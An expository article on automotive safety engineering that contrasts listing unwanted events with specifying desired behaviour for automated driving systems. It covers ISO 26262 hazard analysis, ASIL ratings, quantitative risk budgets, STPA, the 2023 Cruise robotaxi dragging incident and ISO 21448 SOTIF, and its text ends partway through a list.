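# Designing against unwanted events and specifying desired functions in automotive safety engineering

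## Two ways to say that a car is safe

Automotive safety engineering is the part of vehicle development that keeps the risk a car poses to people acceptably low. Engineers have mostly taken a hazard-avoidance approach, working from lists of events that must not happen, such as the brakes coming on by themselves or the steering locking. They look for the causes of each event, then design the car so that the event is rare or does little damage.

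An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. With an ADS in charge, nobody on board decides how fast to go or when to give way, so the developers need to write down what the car should do as well as what it must not do. A success-oriented specification states what the car should do, so that an observer can judge whether its behaviour is correct. This approach overlaps with designing against unwanted events, but the two start from different questions and fail in different ways.

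### Terms and process

A requirement is a checkable statement that the finished product must satisfy, such as "the car stops from 50 km/h within 30 metres on dry asphalt". Developers write the requirements of an ADS for an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which they intend the system to work. If the ODD of a driverless taxi covers only city streets without snow, its developers do not need to teach it to drive on a snowy motorway, but they do need to plan for what it should do when it starts to snow.

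*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) collects the definitions that engineers take from international standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. Every car that engineers call safe therefore still carries some risk, and how much is reasonable depends on society's moral concepts.

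The same paper describes how a hazard leads to harm. Any vehicle in public traffic could in principle hit a pedestrian, but this hazard stays latent until the vehicle behaves dangerously, say by failing to slow down, while a pedestrian is nearby. Harm follows if nobody manages to control the situation. The probability of harm therefore depends on how often the dangerous behaviour arises, how much time the vehicle spends near pedestrians, and how often somebody, usually the driver in a conventional car, can still avert the collision.

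Carmakers commonly organise development as a V. On the left arm, engineers break requirements for the whole vehicle into requirements for systems and then for components. For example, "The car does not injure people at crossings" might lead to a distance at which the perception system must detect a pedestrian, and then to a resolution for the camera. They build the parts at the bottom of the V. On the right arm, they assemble and test the camera, then the perception system, then the car, each against the requirements at the same level on the left. Verification is checking that a product meets its requirements. Validation is checking that the requirements were the right ones, so that a car that meets them all is safe and useful on the road. A car can pass verification and fail validation, because verification compares it only with the written requirements.

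### Why carmakers began with unwanted events

In a conventional car, the driver is responsible for driving correctly. Carmakers do not have to specify how to approach a pedestrian crossing, because traffic law and driving instruction already cover it. Engineers have to prevent malfunctions that interfere with the driving, but the driver can also help keep a malfunction from causing an accident. Nancy Leveson observes in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* that whether an uncommanded steering movement causes an accident depends on the conditions and the driver's skill.

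Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) gave more general engineering reasons for starting from failure in the *Fault Tree Handbook*, written for the US nuclear regulator. A fault tree is a diagram that traces one unwanted event back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. They argue that people agree more easily about failure than about success. Everyone agrees that an aircraft that crashes in flames has failed, but buyers may disagree about whether one that flies high but carries too little is a success. Failures also tend to be discrete events ("valve does not open"), whereas success is a matter of degree along several scales. In theory there are infinitely many ways to fail and to succeed, but in practice there are generally fewer ways to fail. Analysts of the Minuteman missile needed only three fault trees, each for a different unwanted event, to gain an overview of the entire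 system.

These are good reasons, but the last one applies poorly to a driverless car. A car in city traffic interacts with the outside world in many more ways than a missile under guard, which does so in only a few. The handbook gives an example in which a Mr X drives from home to his office and hopes to arrive at 8:30. The chart of what could go wrong includes a flat tyre, broken windscreen wipers, traffic jams and accidents of rising severity. It has no entry for Mr X's judgement, which becomes part of the product once an ADS replaces him.

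### Faults and bad decisions

Functional safety is protection against hazards caused by faults, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. The main automotive standard, ISO 26262, covers it in detail. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) distinguish it from nominal safety, which means that the car makes safe decisions when its hardware and software work without error. They point out that a car with perfect functional safety could still crash into everyone and everything if its decision-making logic were bad. They found no standard for nominal safety at the time, but ISO 21448 has since addressed hazards that arise when nothing is broken.

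In *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles*, Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues (2018) call much the same thing behavioural safety. They illustrate it with their earlier analysis of an unmanned vehicle that protects a roadworks crew by following the crew's vehicle along the hard shoulder of a motorway at up to 6.5 mph (about 10 km/h). They found that in some scenarios without any technical failure, the workers' responsibilities were unclear, so someone might have activated unmanned driving where it was forbidden. An analysis of faults alone would have missed this hazard, which existed even with high-quality software and robust hardware.

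The border between the two kinds of safety depends on the specification. Software that departs from its specification has a fault, while the harm done by software that faithfully follows a bad specification is a problem of nominal safety. Leveson holds that software-related accidents nearly always come from wrong or incomplete requirements rather than from software that fails to meet its specification. In one of her cases, an F-16's computer raised the landing gear at the test pilot's command while the aircraft stood on the runway. Nobody had required the software to check for weight on the wheels, so better verification would not have caught the error. Her examples come mainly from aircraft, so they do not show how often this happens in cars, but the same kind of error can occur there.

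### A crossing behind a parked van

The example used throughout is a car with an ADS travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian crossing. A parked van hides the kerb, so the car's sensors cannot detect anyone standing behind it, and there is oncoming traffic in the other lane. The scene is adapted from Bagschik and colleagues, whose car approaches at 25 mph (about 40 km/h) while two pedestrians wait out of view.

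At 50 km/h, the car needs about 21 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only if it has already slowed to about 32 km/h. The most important decision is therefore whether to slow down before there is any pedestrian to detect.

A short list of unwanted events for this scene might read:

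- The car hits a pedestrian on the crossing.
- The car reaches the crossing too fast to stop for somebody who steps out from behind the van.
- The car swerves into the oncoming lane and hits another vehicle.
- The car stands in its lane for no reason, and a following vehicle runs into it.

And a short list of desired behaviours:

- The car slows on its approach until it could stop within the stretch of road that its sensors show to be clear, allowing for people who may emerge from behind the van.
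- It stops for anyone who is on the crossing or about to step onto it, and drives on once they have crossed.
- It passes the crossing without undue delay when nobody wants to cross.
- It brings its passengers to their destination.

### The car that never moves

Computer scientists make a formal distinction similar to the one between these lists. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) separates two kinds of property that a programmer may want to prove. A safety property means that something will not happen, and a liveness property means that something must happen. They are usually summarized as "nothing bad happens" and "something good eventually happens". Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

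Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both ideas exact. They treat an execution σ as an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and a property P as a set of such sequences, namely the acceptable ones. Write σᵢ for the first i states of σ. Then:

- P is a safety property if, whenever σ is not in P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is not in P for any infinite continuation β.
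- P is a liveness property if, for every finite beginning α, there is some infinite continuation β such that αβ is in P.

A breach of a safety property, such as a collision, therefore happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing later can repair it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any beginning, so a car that has stood still for an hour may yet reach its destination. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the car waits until the pedestrian has crossed and then drives on" splits into "it never drives on before the pedestrian has crossed" and "the pedestrian finishes crossing and the car drives on eventually".

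Safety properties alone allow a system to run properly for a while and then freeze forever, as *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) notes. The equivalent on the road is a car that never moves. It displays none of the desired behaviours, yet it hits no pedestrian, never reaches the crossing too fast and never enters the oncoming lane. Only the fourth unwanted event could still happen, and that is unlikely in a parking bay.

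Nobody proposes to sell such a car, and engineers who work from hazards assume that the vehicle is meant to go somewhere, but milder versions of the problem do occur. Bagschik and colleagues point out that the most conservative strategy at their crossing is to stop completely every time, whether or not anyone is there. A human driver at some point decides to pass, at a speed that reflects the risk he or she personally accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic, and Nolte and colleagues treat lost mobility as a drawback to be balanced against safety. Engineers cannot strike that balance using only a list of unwanted events; they also need a description of what the car is for.

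### Why the formal match is imperfect

The distinction between hazard avoidance and success-oriented specification does not match the one between safety and liveness properties, because adding a deadline to a desired behaviour turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The car drives on eventually" is a liveness property, but "the car drives on within ten seconds of the crossing becoming clear" is a safety property, because once the car has missed the deadline, nothing it does later can undo the violation. Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that, in real-time systems generally, a response within a time limit has many characteristics of safety.

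Deadlines are the normal case in engineering. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2012) observe that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some bound", and often find a liveness property unacceptable without one. A passenger would surely agree. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, show how to write the combined demand on a vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding obstacles:

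◇[0,T] Target ∧ □[0,T] Safe

In words, the vehicle reaches the target within time T and stays in a safe state at every moment up to T. Because T is finite, both requirements are safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense, provided the recorded state includes a clock. The stationary car now violates a safety property by missing its deadline.

Rewording an item can also move it from one list to the other. Bagschik and colleagues start with the hazard that the car approaches the crossing too fast and turn it into the goal of approaching at an adequate speed. Any other hazard can become a requirement in the same way, and "fails to drive on within ten seconds" could be listed as an unwanted event. Engineers in industry also ignore the formal boundary. Sogokon and colleagues note that safety-critical requirements in industry can include deadlines and goals that a system must eventually reach.

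A single collision violates a formal safety property, but when automotive engineers say that something must not happen, they generally mean that its probability must be acceptably low. No car on a public road can meet the formal standard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others, which cannot ensure that none of them hits it.

### What an incomplete list leaves open

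If the wording can always be changed, the two approaches differ in practice in what happens when a list has gaps. Both lists will have gaps, because situations arise on the open road that no developer foresaw.

If the list of unwanted events omits something, the car is in effect allowed to do it. The list above has no entry for a car that stops in a queue with its bonnet across the crossing, so that a wheelchair user has to go round it through moving traffic. No requirement forbids this and no test covers it, so the car passes every check and looks as safe on paper as one that keeps the crossing clear.

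A gap in the list of desired behaviours leaves the right action undefined. Suppose a woman at the kerb waves the car through, and the list doesn't specify how to interpret the gesture. The car should stop if she is about to step onto the crossing, but go if she doesn't want to cross. A programmer will choose a response while writing the code, or the training data will determine one if the system learned to drive from examples. A tester will then have no basis for marking the result right or wrong, but can at least notice that the list lacks an answer if somebody thinks to test the situation.

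Developers can cover such gaps with a default action, and the obvious one is to stop. Bagschik and colleagues choose a complete stop as the fallback at their crossing because stopping is not unusual at city speeds and does not necessarily endanger the passengers. This reasoning would not hold in the fast lane of a motorway or on a level crossing, where someone has to specify what the car should do instead.

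## How hazard analysis turns unwanted events into requirements

Carmakers turn unwanted events into requirements through a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which ISO 26262 prescribes for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. ISO published the standard for passenger cars in 2011 and extended it to lorries, buses and motorcycles in the second edition of 2018. That edition is still current, although ISO has begun work on a third.

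ISO 26262 can matter in court even though it is not a law. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, explains that a manufacturer in Germany can escape liability by proving that a defect could not have been avoided or noticed given the state of technology. Experts treat ISO 26262 as a more or less complete record of that state for functional safety.

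### From the item to the integrity level

The procedure starts with an item definition, which describes what the function under analysis does, its limits and what it interacts with, as seen from outside the vehicle. In the crossing example, the item is the ADS's braking function, including the sensors, software and brakes it needs.

Engineers then look for malfunctions. Many use guide words from the hazard and operability study, a technique that originated in the chemical industry. Applied to "brake for a person on the crossing", they give:

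- No: the car does not brake.
- Too little: it brakes, but too weakly to stop in time.
- Too much: it brakes so hard that it endangers its passengers or the traffic behind.
- Too late: it brakes with full force when the person is already too close.
- Unintended: it brakes although nobody is there.

A malfunction does harm only in certain situations. Brakes that fail in an empty car park may hurt nobody. The engineers therefore combine each malfunction with the operational situations in which the car may find itself, and call a dangerous combination a hazardous event. They give each hazardous event three ratings:

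- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure to the situation runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently).
- Controllability, which is the chance that somebody involved can still avert the harm, runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously the carmaker must develop and check the parts involved. Schildbach gives a simple rule for finding the level from the sum of the three ratings. If none of them is zero, a sum of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10, the maximum, means D. A lower sum or any zero rating means QM (quality management), for which ordinary good engineering practice is enough.

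### Rating two hazards at the crossing

The following ratings for omitted braking and unintended hard braking are illustrative. A real team would need accident data to justify them.

| | Omitted braking | Unintended hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A person is on the crossing and the car approaches at 50 km/h | The crossing is empty and another car follows 10 metres behind |
| Severity | S3 | S2 |
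| Exposure | E4 | E3 |
| Controllability | C3 | C3 |
| Sum | 10 | 8 |
| Integrity level | ASIL D | ASIL B |

An impact at 50 km/h can kill a pedestrian, a city taxi meets people on crossings on almost every trip, and nobody in the car is ready to brake. Failure to brake therefore gets the highest possible rating.

For unintended braking, suppose the ADS brakes at 9 metres per second squared. The driver behind takes one second to react, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. He hits the car at about 35 km/h, which can cause serious injuries but will rarely kill anyone. He has little chance of avoiding the collision, but most drivers keep a longer distance most of the time, so the exposure is E3. A team that considers tailgating very frequent would choose E4 and arrive at ASIL C. A team that keeps E3 but raises the severity to S3, because it pictures a motorcyclist behind the car, would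 also arrive at ASIL C.

### Safety goals that pull against each other

The engineers next write at least one safety goal for each hazardous event that has an ASIL. Here the goals might be "the car does not fail to brake for a person on the crossing" (ASIL D) and "the car does not brake hard without cause" (ASIL B).

Both goals depend on how much evidence of a pedestrian the software requires before it brakes. If it brakes on weak evidence, it will miss fewer pedestrians but stop more often for shadows and plastic bags. Requiring strong evidence has the opposite effect.

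Adding a second detector does not remove the conflict between missing pedestrians and braking needlessly. Suppose that each of two detectors misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and raises a false alarm at one empty crossing in 1,000, and that their errors are independent. If either detector alone can trigger the brakes, the car misses one pedestrian in a million but brakes needlessly at about two empty crossings in 1,000. If both must agree, the car brakes needlessly at one empty crossing in a million but misses about two pedestrians in 1,000. Three detectors with a majority vote have lower rates of both errors than a single detector, but only to the extent that their errors are independent, and a parked van can block the view of all three.

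The integrity levels require engineers to guard more strictly against omitted braking. They do not define how many needless emergency stops are acceptable to avoid one missed pedestrian, so somebody has to decide that outside the procedure.

Unintended braking is also a problem in practice. According to the recall notice *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, recalled 1,194 vehicles in August 2024 because older software could make them brake when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. Smart Cities Dive reports that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened an evaluation of such braking in December 2022.

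In some situations even perfect detection would not satisfy both goals. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) describe an emergency braking assistant with a pedestrian in front of the car and a heavy lorry close behind. They see no obvious way to specify the assistant to avoid both collisions. They argue that an ADS can avoid this conflict because it controls the whole drive and can slow down earlier. An ADS could also slow down earlier at the crossing, but neither safety goal covers slowing down before anyone is visible.

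### From safety goals to parts

A safety goal is too general for the engineer who designs a brake controller, so the team refines it in two stages. Functional safety requirements say what the system must do to meet the goal, without choosing the technology. Technical safety requirements then assign this work to particular hardware and software. For omitted braking, the chain could look like this:

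- Safety goal: the car does not fail to brake for a person on the crossing.
- Functional safety requirement: if the main braking path fails, a backup takes over within 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3 metres.
- Technical safety requirement: two brake controllers have separate power supplies, and the backup takes over when it has received no signal from the main controller for 0.05 seconds.

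Each requirement inherits the highest integrity level among the goals it serves. The brake controller serves both safety goals in the example, so its developers must meet ASIL D. They can lower the level by splitting a requirement between redundant parts that are sufficiently independent.

The level also sets a numerical target for hardware. According to Schildbach, this is at most 10 random failures per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for ASIL B and C. Software has no equivalent target because it does not wear out or fail at random. Its errors come from wrong requirements or coding mistakes, and copies of a program contain the same errors. The standard therefore prescribes how developers should write and check software.

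The team also has to specify a safe state, an operating mode that poses no unreasonable risk and that the system can enter when it detects a fault. For an emergency braking assistant, the safe state is usually "off", because the driver can brake as in any other car. Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 is tacitly based on this kind of function. In a car without a driver, switching off the braking function prevents unintended braking but also leaves the car unable to brake when it should. So the system has to keep working after a fault, at least until it has brought the car to a suitable place.

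### What changes without a driver

Removing the driver most obviously affects the controllability rating. If the emergency braking assistant in a conventional car overlooks a pedestrian, an attentive driver will often brake anyway, so a team might choose C1. With S3 and E4, the sum is 8, or ASIL B. Without a driver, the same failure is rated C3, which makes it ASIL D. Schildbach expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 for automated vehicles in general, which gives most of their safety goals high ASILs. Although other road users can still avert some collisions, the rating then does little to distinguish urgent hazards from less urgent ones.

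Exposure is harder to fix. In a conventional car, engineers can estimate from driving statistics how often the driver needs to brake hard, but Warg and colleagues object that the way an ADS drives partly determines this. In their example, a fault limits braking to 4 metres per second squared. A human driver who expects full braking power may be in danger. An ADS can account for a known limit by driving more slowly and leaving larger gaps, and if its developers have already designed it to avoid braking above 3 metres per second squared for comfort, it will rarely need more than 4. Engineers therefore need to know how the car drives before they can estimate exposure, but they are supposed to use that estimate to derive requirements for how it drives.

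The number of situations also grows quickly. In *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development*, Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020) report on an earlier team that followed ISO 26262 closely for the slow roadworks vehicle described above. The team identified 37 potential malfunctions and 108 relevant scenes, and generated more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios. Automatic filtering still left 750 for experts to assess by hand, and a city taxi has far more scenarios than the roadworks vehicle.

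Graubohm and colleagues reduce the work by ignoring causes at first. A wrong map position, a steering fault and a planning error can all send the car into the oncoming lane, and the danger to an oncoming driver is the same in each case. They therefore consider only six deviations: acceleration, deceleration and a change of course can each be missing when the situation requires it or improper when it occurs. All 37 malfunctions of the roadworks vehicle fit into these six. The engineers still have to trace each hazard back to its possible causes later, and the number of scenes does not shrink.

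Even a complete list of hazards does not show whether their combined risk is acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) observes that, in practice, engineers judge whether the risk from each hazard is reasonable, and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to quantify the total. This matters little for an airbag with a handful of safety goals. But if an ADS had 500 goals, and random hardware failures violated each of them 10 times per billion hours, there would be a violation every 200,000 hours on average. A fleet of 1,000 taxis driving ten hours a day would drive that many hours in 20 days. Not every violation injures somebody, and Schildbach notes that finished systems usually do far better than the targets, but engineers could complete the procedure without learning the total.

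### The specification behind the word "malfunction"

ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour of an item "with respect to its design intent". In a conventional car, the driver supplies most of that intent through the pedals. If the driver presses the brake pedal and the car does not slow down, engineers can tell that the brakes have malfunctioned without having to define good driving.

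An ADS has no driver's pedal input to compare its braking with, so analysts must specify when the car should brake before they can apply guide words such as "too late" or "unintended". Graubohm and colleagues acknowledge this. In their example, a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction and waits in the middle of the road. Before looking for hazards, they write down the desired behaviour: the car slows down, moves as far from the pedestrian as its lane allows and passes at low speed. They need this description to identify "absence of required speed adjustment" as a deviation.

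*Risk Management Core* (2023) illustrates the dependence with explicit rules. Under one rule, the car treats a detected pedestrian near a crosswalk as intending to use it. Another requires the car to stop for a pedestrian who intends to cross. Where the rules do not require a stop, the car may continue at its target speed, and doing so is correct under the specification.

If the design intent is to "brake for detected pedestrians" and does not cover pedestrians hidden behind a parked van, a car that passes the van at 50 km/h has not malfunctioned. An engineer who happens to think of the van during the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) can find this gap, but the procedure takes the description of how the car should drive as an input and has no step for writing it.

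### Budgets in place of situations

Warg and colleagues propose replacing the HARA with a "quantitative risk norm". Engineers set a limit for how often each class of harm may occur, rather than listing situations and malfunctions. They then divide all possible incidents into types, such as "the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h", and make each type one safety goal with a maximum frequency.

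Write fₖ for the permitted frequency of incident type k, pₖⱼ for the share of those incidents that cause harm of class j, and Fⱼ for the limit on that class. The budget holds if, for every class j:

f₁p₁ⱼ + f₂p₂ⱼ + … + fₙpₙⱼ < Fⱼ

The paper gives no frequencies, so the numbers below are invented. The budget includes only three incident types, and for collisions below 10 km/h it uses the paper's illustrative split of 70% light and 30% more serious injuries. All figures are per 100 million hours of driving.

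| Incident type | Permitted incidents | Light injury | Serious injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h | 40 | 28 | 12 | 0 |
| Car hits a pedestrian or cyclist at 10 to 70 km/h | 20 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind | 60 | 54 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 120 | 88 | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Limit | | 100 | 30 | 5 |

The budget puts omitted and unintended braking on the same scale. Suppose the developers let the car brake on weaker evidence. Faster collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fall from 20 to 15, but rear-end collisions rise from 60 to 100. Expected deaths drop from 4.6 to 4, but light injuries rise from 88 to 122.5 and exceed their limit, so the norm forbids the change. The budget makes this trade-off visible, and the developers may decide that the limit on light injuries was too strict.

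The approach also addresses completeness, because engineers can define incident types so that every conceivable collision falls into exactly one of them, even though nobody can list every situation on the road. The limits apply whatever the cause, so incidents due to faulty hardware, software errors and weak sensors all count toward them.

Warg and colleagues acknowledge that this approach moves much of the difficulty to other tasks. Engineers still have to study situations to design a car that stays within the budget, and they need good accident data for the injury shares. Society has to decide on the limits, and even a low total does not determine who bears the risk. Warg and colleagues give the example of a norm whose few permitted deaths are all those of children, because children are harder to avoid, which they consider hardly acceptable. Some people will also object to a document that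 permits a number of deaths, to which they reply that current standards do so implicitly.

A more basic limitation is that the norm covers only unwanted outcomes, so a car that never moved would meet almost any such norm. Warg and colleagues describe the intended function as driving safely from A to B and regard it as safe by definition, but a programmer cannot work out from this description what the car should do behind the parked van.

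### Commands that are wrong in context

Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) instead treats safety as a control problem. An accident can happen because a part breaks, but also because the commands between working parts are wrong for the circumstances.

In an STPA, analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a pedestrian, and the hazardous states of the whole system that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between the people and components in the system. For a robotaxi, it would include the driving software and the brakes, as well as the remote staff who help stranded cars and the managers who decide where the fleet operates.

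Next, they examine each command for ways in which it could be unsafe. At the crossing, this might give:

- A necessary command is missing: the software does not command braking while somebody is on the crossing.
- A command is dangerous in its context: the software commands hard braking on an empty road with a lorry close behind.
- The timing or order is wrong: the software commands the car to drive on before the pedestrian has cleared the lane.
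- The command lasts too long or ends too soon: the software releases the brakes while a child is still in front of the car.

Finally, the analysts ask why a controller might issue such a command. Often its model of the world is wrong. The software may have lost track of the child and registered the road as clear. A search for broken parts would find nothing, because "drive on" is usually a correct command and the car carries it out correctly. The analysts turn the unsafe command into a constraint, such as "the car does not drive on until it has confirmed that everyone it detected has left its path".

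The list resembles the guide words of a HARA, but in STPA, analysts classify a command as unsafe if it leads to a hazardous state in a given context, even if the designers intended it. They can therefore find a bad specification, whereas analysts who look for departures from design intent assume the specification is correct. STPA is qualitative, so it gives no frequencies, and analysts can still overlook a context. The constraints it produces also don't specify how the car should make progress.

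### The pullover in San Francisco

For an automated vehicle, the counterpart of a safe state is commonly a minimal risk condition, in which the vehicle is stable and stopped to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) warns in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal. The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 shows that trying to reach such a condition can itself injure someone.

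Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) contains a redacted analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. A Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian in the lane next to a Cruise robotaxi and threw her into the robotaxi's path. She landed about 6.5 metres from the point of impact, 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. The robotaxi began to brake 0.25 seconds before hitting her at about 30 km/h, and stopped with her underneath.

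About a twentieth of a second later, by Koopman's timeline, the car began moving again to pull over. It dragged her roughly 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. It stopped only because her body was obstructing one of the wheels and the software detected that this wheel was turning differently from the others. Otherwise, Koopman writes, it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

Koopman and Exponent differ over whether the car could have avoided the initial impact. Koopman argues that it could have by reacting at once. By Exponent's figures, the car would have had to start braking the moment she landed, which leaves no margin. Exponent also concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. For the pullover, however, it concludes that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports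 show Cruise in the best possible light, but this finding goes against Cruise, which commissioned the analysis.

Cruise designed the car to pull over after some collisions, and told NHTSA in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that the manoeuvre was meant to minimise safety risks and other disruption. The car would either pull out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Both responses make sense in some cases. A car that stays in a live lane can cause another collision or block an ambulance. Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis influenced the decision to move so quickly.

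Exponent traced the mistake to the software, which had registered the collision as a side impact and so triggered a pullover instead of an emergency stop. The software had also estimated the pedestrian's position incorrectly. A camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. According to Koopman, Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and said that with its new software the car would have stayed stationary.

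In STPA terms, pulling over was an unsafe control action because a person was under the vehicle, though the same command may be right after a scrape with another car. The control structure would also have included the remote staff, who connected within five seconds, when the car was already moving. Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where all nearby pedestrians and cyclists are, including any under the vehicle, and that it should wait briefly for remote help. These constraints are easy to write down now, but we can't tell from the crash whether analysts using STPA would have thought of them beforehand.

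*From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2018) sets the safety goal that the vehicle can always reach the "safest possible state" with respect to the hazards identified and present in its situation, instead of naming one fixed safe state. This is better than a rule to always stop or always pull over, but it helps only with hazards that the vehicle or its developers have identified. The Cruise car already selected its response to suit the situation, and it pulled over because it had not identified the person underneath it.

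## How the standards came to cover a car that works as designed

If a car passes the parked van at 50 km/h because nobody specified a lower speed, it has no fault for ISO 26262 to address. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases, under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). ISO first published it in 2019 as a publicly available specification, a preliminary kind of standard. In June 2022 it replaced this with a full standard for all levels of driving automation, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022).

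According to ISO, ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 drops this assumption. Its definition of a hazard replaces "malfunctioning" behaviour with "hazardous" behaviour, so it also covers hazards created by a car that is doing exactly what its developers intended.

The standard applies to functions that need an accurate picture of the car's surroundings and get it from complex sensors and algorithms. It doesn't apply to cyberattacks, or to airbags and stability control, for which engineers already have trusted methods.

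### Two kinds of insufficiency

ISO defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. There are two kinds:

- An insufficiency of specification is a specification, often an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In one of ISO's examples, nobody has fully specified the distance that a cruise control should keep from the vehicle in front. In another, the specification omits an uncommon road sign.
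- A performance insufficiency is a technical limit that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as the range of a sensor or the available computing power.

An insufficiency stays latent until a triggering condition, which is a specific condition of the scenario, activates it and sets off the car's dangerous reaction. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The performance insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

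Another part of the system can compensate for an insufficiency. A camera dazzled by low sun may do no harm if the radar still detects the vehicle ahead. But the software company itemis points out that a second camera of the same type doesn't help against a performance limit, because it has the same weakness.

People can also trigger hazardous behaviour. If a driver switches on a motorway function in a city, the car may ignore a stop sign. ISO calls this direct misuse and treats it as a potential triggering condition. Falling asleep while supervising the system is indirect misuse, because the driver doesn't cause the system's error but can no longer correct it. A robotaxi has no supervising driver, but a passenger can still misuse it indirectly by unbuckling her seat belt, which may make her injuries worse in a crash.

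### The van as a triggering condition

Suppose the specification for the crossing requires the car to brake for detected pedestrians and otherwise to drive at 50 km/h. A pedestrian steps out from behind the van, 10 metres ahead. The camera detects her at once and the car brakes as designed, but it still hits her at about 44 km/h, given the reaction time and deceleration assumed earlier. The van is the triggering condition, and the insufficiency is in the specification, which does not specify how fast to approach when something hides the kerb.

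Suppose the developers add a rule that the car must slow to 32 km/h in such places, but the perception software wrongly registers the area behind the van as clear. The car stays at 50 km/h and hits the pedestrian as before. The triggering condition is the same, but this time the car has a performance insufficiency.

Performance limits and insufficient specifications can be hard to tell apart. For example, no camera can see through a van. An engineer who wants to install a sensor on a lamp post would call this a performance limit, while a colleague who accepts the limit and wants the car to slow down would call the specification insufficient. Both are right, and a team that records only one description may overlook the other remedy.

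### From specification to release

The order of the standard's main clauses shows how the work proceeds. For the crossing, it might go like this:

1. The developers specify the function and design the system. They describe how the car should behave at crossings and record the known limits of its sensors.
2. They identify hazards, much as in a HARA but without assuming a fault, and set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. ISO's example of a criterion is one accident per X km, derived from traffic statistics.
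3. They look for potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions in the planning software, the sensors, the actuators and the ways people may misuse the car. Somebody thinks of the van, and the team decides that the car's response to it is not acceptable.
4. They modify the function and update the specification.
5. They test known scenarios, checking sensing, planning and actuation separately and then the complete car.
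6. They look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet and estimate the risk from those that remain.
7. They judge whether the evidence supports release.
8. After release, they monitor the fleet and deal with new problems.

The standard lists several kinds of modification for the fourth step. The team could improve the system by adding a sensor, or restrict the function by excluding streets where vans park next to crossings. The standard also lists handing control to a human, but a remote operator could not react within the second or so available at the crossing.

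The steps form a loop because a modification can be insufficient. The new limit of 32 km/h is low enough only if the pedestrian steps out at least 10 metres ahead. At 6 metres, the car must have slowed to about 23 km/h. A team that finds in testing that the limit is too high has to return to the specification.

To decide whether the risk is low enough, the team needs a validation target, a test result that would show with sufficient confidence that the car meets an acceptance criterion. ISO's example is an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour. The standard's definitions give no values for X or Y.

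### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four classes, depending on whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

- Known and not hazardous: the developers have tested the approach to a crossing with a clear view, and the car stops in time.
- Known and hazardous: the developers know that the car can't stop for somebody who steps out from behind the van, but have not fixed the problem.
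- Unknown and hazardous: a lorry with a mirrored side reflects the empty pavement opposite, and the software would register the kerb as clear. Nobody has thought of this.
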